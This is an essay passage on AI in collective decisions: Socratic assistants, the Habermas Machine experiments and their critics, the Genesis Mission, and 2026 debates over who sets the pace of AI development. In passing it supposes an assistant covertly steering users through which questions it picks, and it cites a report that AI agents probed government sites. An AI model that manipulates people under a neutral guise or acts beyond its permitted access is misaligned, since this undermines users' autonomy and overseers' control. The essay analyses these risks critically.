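None of these researchers tested a Socratic assistant, so the evidence bears on it only indirectly.

Hackenburg's results are somewhat reassuring, because if AI persuades mainly through the number of claims it makes, an assistant that asks one short question at a time loses most of that advantage. But the slowed-down AI still moved people nearly ten points, about as far as the coached debaters did. Human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those built on facts. So open questions don't seem to be especially persuasive, though this comparison groups them with stories and relies on the persuaders' own accounts of what they did.

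The medical findings are less comforting. An assistant has to choose which objections to raise, and a model that gives autonomy little weight may never prompt a patient to consider whether she would rather refuse the treatment. She would then give her own answers to questions that reflected somebody else's priorities.

Sharma's rating scale can't establish whether people's value judgements stay their own after AI help. An AI gets the best rating for value judgements if it helps a user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. A sincere Socratic assistant would get that rating by definition, but an assistant that steered people through its choice of questions might get it too, because a rater who sees a single conversation cannot know what the assistant left out.

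If people prefer verdicts, as the thumbs-up figures suggest, a company that trains its assistant on user ratings may find that it asks fewer questions and gives more verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested a related effect with 360 prompts written to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. They selected the answers rated highest by a preference model, a program used in training to predict which answers people will like. This neither increased nor reduced the share of answers that took over. Ordinary training might therefore not undermine a Socratic assistant, but it wouldn't help keep it Socratic.

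### An experiment these studies leave out

None of these studies compared an assistant that questions people, one that advises them and no AI by surveying people months later about whether they still stood by their judgements. Wu and colleagues' test of moral assistants could not make this comparison either, because its users followed a script.

Such an experiment could use a real local decision, such as the taxi permit. Residents would first write down their verdict, their reasons and what they care about most. The organisers would then assign them at random to one of three groups for half an hour:

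- One group talks to an assistant that only asks questions.
- Another talks to an assistant that recommends a verdict and argues for it.
- The third reads the same facts and makes notes alone.

Both assistants should run on the same model and draw on the same facts. In each AI group, half the assistants would be instructed to favour the taxis and half to oppose them. The gap between the two halves in the share of residents who say yes would measure how far the assistant steers people. If 62% of residents said yes after advice in favour and 41% after advice against, the advice moved the result by 21 points. If 54% and 50% said yes after the assistant's questions instead, the questions moved it by four points.

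Three months later, the residents would explain their view and the best objection to it without AI help, and raters who didn't know which group each resident was in would score the explanations. The organisers would ask the residents whether they stood by their judgement. They would then show each resident in the AI groups her old conversation and tell her which side the assistant had favoured. Everyone would get a good case for the opposite verdict, and the organisers would ask again. The second answer matters more, because by then she would know about the influence and have heard the other side.

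The study would need about 290 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% of people standing by their judgement. A fifth of Lyu's participants dropped out over three weeks, so the organisers should recruit at least 1,100 in total, and probably more for a study that lasts three months.

If questions steered people less than advice did, and more of the residents who got questions stood by their judgements after learning everything, Lara and Deckers would have the evidence they lacked. It would be more troubling if questions steered people just as much but left them more attached to the outcome, because those residents would be proud of a view that somebody else had picked for them. Or nearly everyone in all three groups might stand by whatever they now thought, which would make later endorsement a poor test. Researchers would then have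 to rely more on the steering gap and the quality of people's reasons.

A single half-hour conversation would be weak evidence about how an assistant affects someone who consults it every evening for a year. A company that already runs an assistant could study long-term use by asking for volunteers and randomly giving some of them a version that only asks questions. It would have to continue the trial even if that version got fewer thumbs-up.

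## Who must answer for collective choices about technology

Even if every councillor can explain her view of the taxis and still stands by it months later, the council must make one choice for the whole city. The taxi drivers, the parents and the wheelchair user will have to live with that choice whether they agree or not. Their children may have to as well, because a city that has rebuilt its kerbs and lost its drivers cannot easily go back. So it matters who has the right to choose, and who can make those decision-makers explain their choice.

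### Good decisions that nobody can follow

An AI system could make good choices for the city and still have no right to make them. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argued that rule by algorithm, or "algocracy", threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. In outline, his argument is:

1. Public decisions bind people who never agreed to them, so the procedure for making them has to be legitimate.
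2. A legitimate procedure lets the people it affects take part, and gives them reasons they can understand.
3. As public bodies rely more on algorithms, people can do less of both.
4. Rule by algorithm therefore threatens legitimacy, even when its results are good.

Danaher set aside worries about privacy and data protection, so better data protection would not answer his argument. He modelled it on David Estlund's case against rule by experts, which is that knowing best does not entitle anyone to rule.

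Suppose an AI system writes the taxi permit, with 300 conditions drawn from the records of forty cities, and injuries fall by a fifth. A man finds a taxi stop outside his bedroom window. He can complain, but he can't challenge the reasons for putting it there because nobody at city hall can tell him what they are.

Danaher considered two responses, which he called resistance and accommodation. Resistance means keeping algorithms out of public decisions. Accommodation means finding ways for humans to follow and take part in what the algorithms do. He doubted that either would work unless people gave up other things they value.

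*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights, or of duties that officials owe the public. If a tax office hides how it calculates bills, for example, people cannot use their right to appeal. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so standards designed for human rulers may not apply to them.

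The secret ballot supports the first part of this reply. Nobody learns why each voter chose as she did, and few people think that makes an election illegitimate. But the point about algorithms doesn't excuse the council, which owes residents reasons and chose to use the system. Even without following every calculation, the council can explain why it chose the system, what limits it set and how residents can appeal. How much more it owes depends on the stakes. Saying that the software chose the location might be enough for a bicycle rack, but a rule that takes away drivers' livelihoods needs a fuller explanation.

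### How the Habermas Machine works

Danaher worried that algorithms would leave people fewer chances to take part, but AI might also let more people take part. A good mediator can find words that opposing sides will accept, but can read only a limited number of opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, described an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their summary, proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

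The machine handles a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" in about fifteen minutes:

1. Each person in a group of about five privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements that the group will see.
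5. People rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system drafts revised statements from the critiques and selects among them as before. People rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule has a large influence on the result. Suppose five residents discuss the taxis and the machine has three drafts, which propose admitting them, refusing them or running a one-year trial. It predicts these rankings:

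| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commuters | Admit | Trial | Refuse |
| Two taxi drivers | Refuse | Trial | Admit |
| The wheelchair user | Trial | Admit | Refuse |

The machine's rule compares the drafts in pairs. The trial beats both alternatives by three to two: the drivers and the wheelchair user prefer it to admission, and the commuters and the wheelchair user prefer it to refusal. So the trial wins, although only one person ranks it first. If the machine counted only first choices, admission and refusal would tie with two each and the trial would come last.

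Tessler and colleagues chose a rule under which near-duplicate drafts don't split the vote, so a second draft in favour of admission would not hurt the first. This is sensible when a model can write dozens of similar drafts. But each voting rule reflects a view about what makes a compromise fair, and the residents did not choose this rule.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator and wrote statements for the other five. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, about 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

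Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. Since the human mediators were not professionals, 56% is a modest advantage. The machine's larger advantage is speed, because it took seconds and the mediators took minutes.

The critiques seem to have helped. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might prefer a statement just because they worked on it, so the researchers asked another 245 people to write critiques and then compare statements that used those critiques with statements that ignored them. They preferred the statements that used their critiques.

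Tessler and colleagues also estimated where each statement fell between the two sides of a question. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's own opinions were still more likely to move towards the majority than away from it.

The researchers measured agreement within each group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a four-to-one split scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and the share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's written opinions without mediation, and their scores did not change.

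That comparison is limited because the people without a mediator also had no conversation with each other. Nobody tested the machine against five people arguing around a table. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence in rounds that the human mediators had won, so mediation in general may explain the effect.

The machine then ran an online citizens' assembly for 200 people who were representative of the British population. They met for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. Opinion moved on five of them:

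| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit did not change. But a minority became a majority on asylum and national pride.

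Tessler and colleagues checked whether statements that leaned towards a position pulled people in that direction, and found no significant link. This makes a strong bias unlikely, but a test of this size could miss a small one, which could be enough to move support from 49% to 51%.

### Trust in a neutral machine

In a 2025 letter to *Science*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned why participants had rated the process so well. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suggest that people may have seen the machine as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as how it ranks statements. A commuter who believes the machine discovered a consensus for a trial would probably trust it less if she learned that another way of counting puts the trial last.

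Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a similar concern in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. People who think a statement is neutral may examine it less carefully, and they may judge the same words differently depending on whether a person or a machine wrote them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same statements, telling one group that a neighbour wrote them and the other that a machine did.

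Sætra also points out that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand one another. This matters to a city because the commuters and the drivers will have to deal with each other again after the vote.

### Agreement on somebody else's question

The political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that participants had no control over the agenda. A language model wrote the questions, starting from the designers' examples, and the designers removed any questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. He contrasts this with the political scientist Robert Dahl's criterion that members of a democratic association should decide what goes on its agenda. One example asked whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and Palomo Hernández notes that the designers could have included the regulation of big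 technology companies instead.

He admits that writing questions is not strictly part of the machine, so a group could bring its own. His objection therefore applies mainly to how the researchers ran the experiment. But none of the seven steps lets people change the question. If a resident thinks the council should be discussing late buses instead of taxis, she can say so in the opinion she writes, but the resulting statement will still answer a question about taxis.

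He also objects that participants in the process write and rank alone, so they never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees. If they change their minds, they do so after reading a text that software selected because it predicted they would accept it, not because a fellow citizen persuaded them.

Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers misread Habermas, who in 2022 called consensus "unattainable". He reads Habermas as saying that people should enter a discussion open to agreement, that the discussion can succeed without reaching it, and that any result must remain open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation.

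Part of this criticism goes too far. Palomo Hernández claims that the machine has failed if it does not produce an agreement, but a group statement can record a disagreement. He also calls its standard of fairness utilitarian. That description fits a 2022 prototype, which averaged predicted approval, better than the later version, which combines rankings. Still, the designers trained the machine to write statements that people endorse. A draft that bluntly states an irreconcilable conflict will probably lose to one that everybody can accept, even when the blunt draft would be more useful to the council.

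### People who act together

In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) make a broader criticism of technosolutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems, which they see in efforts to improve citizens' assemblies with AI. They observed two European Citizens' Panels, which bring ordinary citizens together to advise the European Union. At one, the organisers gave participants virtual-reality goggles and avatars, which older people found difficult to use and which added nothing to the discussion. At the other, the organisers used AI to make pictures of imaginary people whom the policy should help. Several of the pictures showed women of colour, a group mostly missing from the panel itself.

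These stories describe poor uses of technology that better organisers could have avoided. The more important objection is that such assemblies treat people as separate individuals and leave out parties, trade unions and social movements. *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly objects that deliberative uses of AI tend to ignore the organised factions that compete for political power. A union of taxi drivers can strike, hire a lawyer or refuse to cooperate until the city helps with the car loans, but five drivers who each type a paragraph into a form can do none of this, even if the machine gives their paragraphs extra weight.

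Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that a few large companies own most AI and benefit when it looks democratic. This is a reason to ask who runs an AI mediator, but it does not show that the mediator's statements are bad. A council could negotiate with the union and also use the mediator to hear from residents who belong to no organized group.

### The developers' later defence

The developers have since replied to some of these concerns. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that they now present AI mediation as a way through a trilemma that the political scientist James Fishkin described. Mass participation, careful deliberation and an equal voice for everyone are hard to achieve together. A referendum gives millions of people an equal vote but little discussion, while a citizens' assembly allows good discussion but includes very few people.

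The developers describe common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whatever they privately believe. Common ground could be a list of what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees, which would give the next meeting an agenda. The developers say the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise and reject, and they do not intend the system to produce binding policy by itself. To deal with misplaced trust, they suggest showing participants the rankings the machine predicted for them, so that participants can correct mistakes. They accept that people who never meet may not develop trust or empathy, but they want critics to consider the disadvantage to everyone who has no seat in a small assembly.

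For a thousand residents, they propose a hundred virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, then among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level and check them more easily than one summary of a thousand opinions.

This could still leave out the views of a minority spread thinly across the tables. If one resident at every table needed a ramp and every table's statement omitted her point, a hundred people would have raised it, but it would never reach the next level. Minorities in the experiments averaged 29% of their group, so the good results for them may not apply to a minority of one in ten.

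The defence deals fairly well with the charge that the machine forces agreement, but less well with concerns about control of the agenda. The developers leave open who should train and run such a system. People are also likely to exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement their way once a real permit depends on it, and the developers don't yet know what would happen if they did.

*Habermolt* considers letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because even with a fast mediator, people have to read, write and come back. A resident could then influence city decisions without spending an evening on them. But she would miss the arguments that might have changed her mind, and she could find it hard to explain what her representative had accepted for her.

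### Help with inquiry or part of the decision

When the AI finds that commuters and drivers would both accept a trial, it helps the council with its inquiry, much as a survey would. The council can still vote against the trial.

Software that helps residents produce a statement becomes part of the council's decision when the statement limits what the council can choose. If the councillors receive only the winning draft, the options of admission, refusal and the late bus have been removed before the vote. If the council has promised to adopt whatever wins, it has little left to decide. Residents would still rank the final drafts, but the software would have chosen which drafts they saw.

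Whether the machine remains an aid to inquiry depends on how the council uses it. The council should receive the losing drafts and the critiques along with the winning draft, vote later, and remain free to refuse. Somebody must also answer for the question and the counting rule. Even then, the machine may influence the result, since two positions in the citizens' assembly gained a majority during the discussions. Any good public debate can also do this, and people would normally welcome it if they could see who had organised the debate and on what terms.

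### The Genesis Mission

A national research programme is harder to redirect than a council, which can hold another meeting if it asked the wrong question. The Genesis Mission, which the United States Department of Energy announced in late 2025, is meant to link supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies across the national laboratories and double scientific productivity within ten years. Its AI agents would propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results.

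In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) argues that a programme like Genesis captures the scientific agenda. Thousands of researchers have traditionally followed their own curiosity, and some made discoveries nobody had planned, such as penicillin and the link between a bacterium and stomach ulcers. In Genesis, a small number of political and industrial actors set the priorities, with Nvidia and OpenAI among the partners. Climate science is missing from those priorities, and Jeannot considers the omission deliberate because the administration has downgraded climate research elsewhere. He expects work on questions outside the programme to become slower, less visible and harder to fund.

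President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 2025) supports part of this. It gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to list at least twenty scientific challenges and named six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Climate science was not among them. But the order did not forbid climate research or give a reason for leaving it out, so Jeannot's claim about the motive is an inference. The Secretary must also update the list every year to reflect the administration's priorities, so the agenda can change, though mainly when the government wants it to.

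An elected government has a right to set priorities for public money, and a professor who follows her curiosity has no mandate from voters, so it is not enough to object that politicians chose the questions. The arrangement is weaker on accountability. The Secretary reports each year to the President, who appointed him and presumably shares his priorities. Congress controls the budget and could ask harder questions. Voters can replace the administration, but as Jeannot points out, the infrastructure it built will remain and limit what the next one can do.

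### Who sets the priorities at an AI company

Private companies also choose research questions whose answers may affect everyone. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

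The statement is plausible for now. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. But the statement covers less than it seems to, because a system that writes and selects the specific questions within a priority still has considerable influence, as Fujimura's runs showed.

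OpenAI also did not claim that the people who set its priorities answer to the public. A company whose executives choose every goal is literally under human direction, but not in Heidari and Mohseni's sense, which gives affected communities a say. Its employees answer to managers and the managers to a board, but a teacher or nurse whose job the research may change is in no position to ask why the company chose it.

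The company could make the statement checkable by publishing its main research priorities, who approved each one and which proposals came from AI. It would have good reasons, such as competition and security, to keep some of this secret, but an outside body could read the confidential parts.

### Who may decide how fast AI develops

The same problem arises on a larger scale in the dispute over the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised the same (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026).

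Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). That month, Axios published a report headlined *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*.

Companies have meanwhile made such choices alone. Later in September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). The company decided when to stop and what would justify starting again. A company can also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety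 restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026).

The companies that develop AI know more about their models than anyone else, and they can stop work faster than a legislature can. This gives them good reason to pause in an emergency, but not the right to set the pace for everybody. Going faster exposes people to risks they did not accept, while going slower may delay a treatment that a patient needs. Either way, people outside the companies bear much of the harm. An agreement among the companies would not solve this, because those people would not be parties to it.

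On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump also planned to name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). In early October he chose Jay Clayton, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026).

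The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In Bovens's terms, an auditor could give the companies somebody to answer to, but the consequences would largely be bad publicity or the President's displeasure. That is little accountability for a decision that may affect the whole world. American voters can at least remove a president whose policy they dislike, while people in other countries have to rely on their own governments to negotiate for them.

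Local bodies have also started asking questions about AI. On 5 October, the New York City Council heard from current and recently departed employees of AI companies, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (October 2026). A city cannot control how fast AI develops worldwide, but a public hearing lets residents see what the companies can and cannot explain.

### Who answers for the taxis

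The imagined council has an easier task, because the law gives it the decision and its residents can vote it out. The table below shows how it could assign the steps, and the last column marks the rows where the four positions disagree.

| Step | What AI may do | Who answers | To whom | Record that allows a challenge | Do the positions disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the area | Sort residents' complaints and suggest topics | The council leader | The full council | The complaints and the system's instructions | **Yes** |
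| Proposing questions | Add to a list that people have started | The head of the council's staff | Residents, who have a month to add more | The full list, with the source of each question | **Yes** |
| Selecting questions | Rank the list and give reasons | The committee chair | Residents and the local newspaper | The rejected questions and the reasons for the choice | **Yes** |
| Gathering evidence | Search, analyse and summarise | A named analyst | Councillors and the audit office | The data, sources and confidence levels | No |
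| Weighing values | Question councillors and draft possible common ground | Each councillor, for her own view | Colleagues and voters | All drafts, the critiques and the counting rule | **Yes** |
| Deciding | Recommend a vote, then share out night taxis within set limits | The whole council | Voters and the courts | The recorded vote, the limits and their end date | **Yes** |
| Answering for the result | Assemble the documents | The council leader | Residents, including anyone the taxis injure | Accident reports, waiting times and the council's replies | No |

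The disagreements in the first two rows are from people who want the questions to come from humans. Branas and Levine would object to suggested topics and to machine-written additions, even if residents had written their own questions first. Someone who accepts that AI may make some value choices could let the system select minor studies by itself, while defenders of the other positions would want a person to select them.

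When the council weighs values, defenders of a Socratic assistant would allow the questions but be wary of the drafts, which bring the councillors close to a verdict. Those who want AI to propose and people to choose would accept both. The dispute over the decision itself concerns the night taxis. Heidari and Mohseni might also accept the arrangement if the council could show that the choices really are routine.

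Evidence raises fewer problems, as long as the analyst discloses any value judgements in the methods. None of the positions would allow the council to use the software as a substitute for answering to residents itself.

The records are useful only if somebody can act on them. Suppose the city admits the taxis and the wheelchair user still waits two hours for a ride at night. She finds on the published list that the committee rejected her question about night access because there was no data. She can ask the chair at a public meeting why the council did not pay somebody to collect it. The chair's answer would not be adequate if he said only that the system had ranked her question eleventh.
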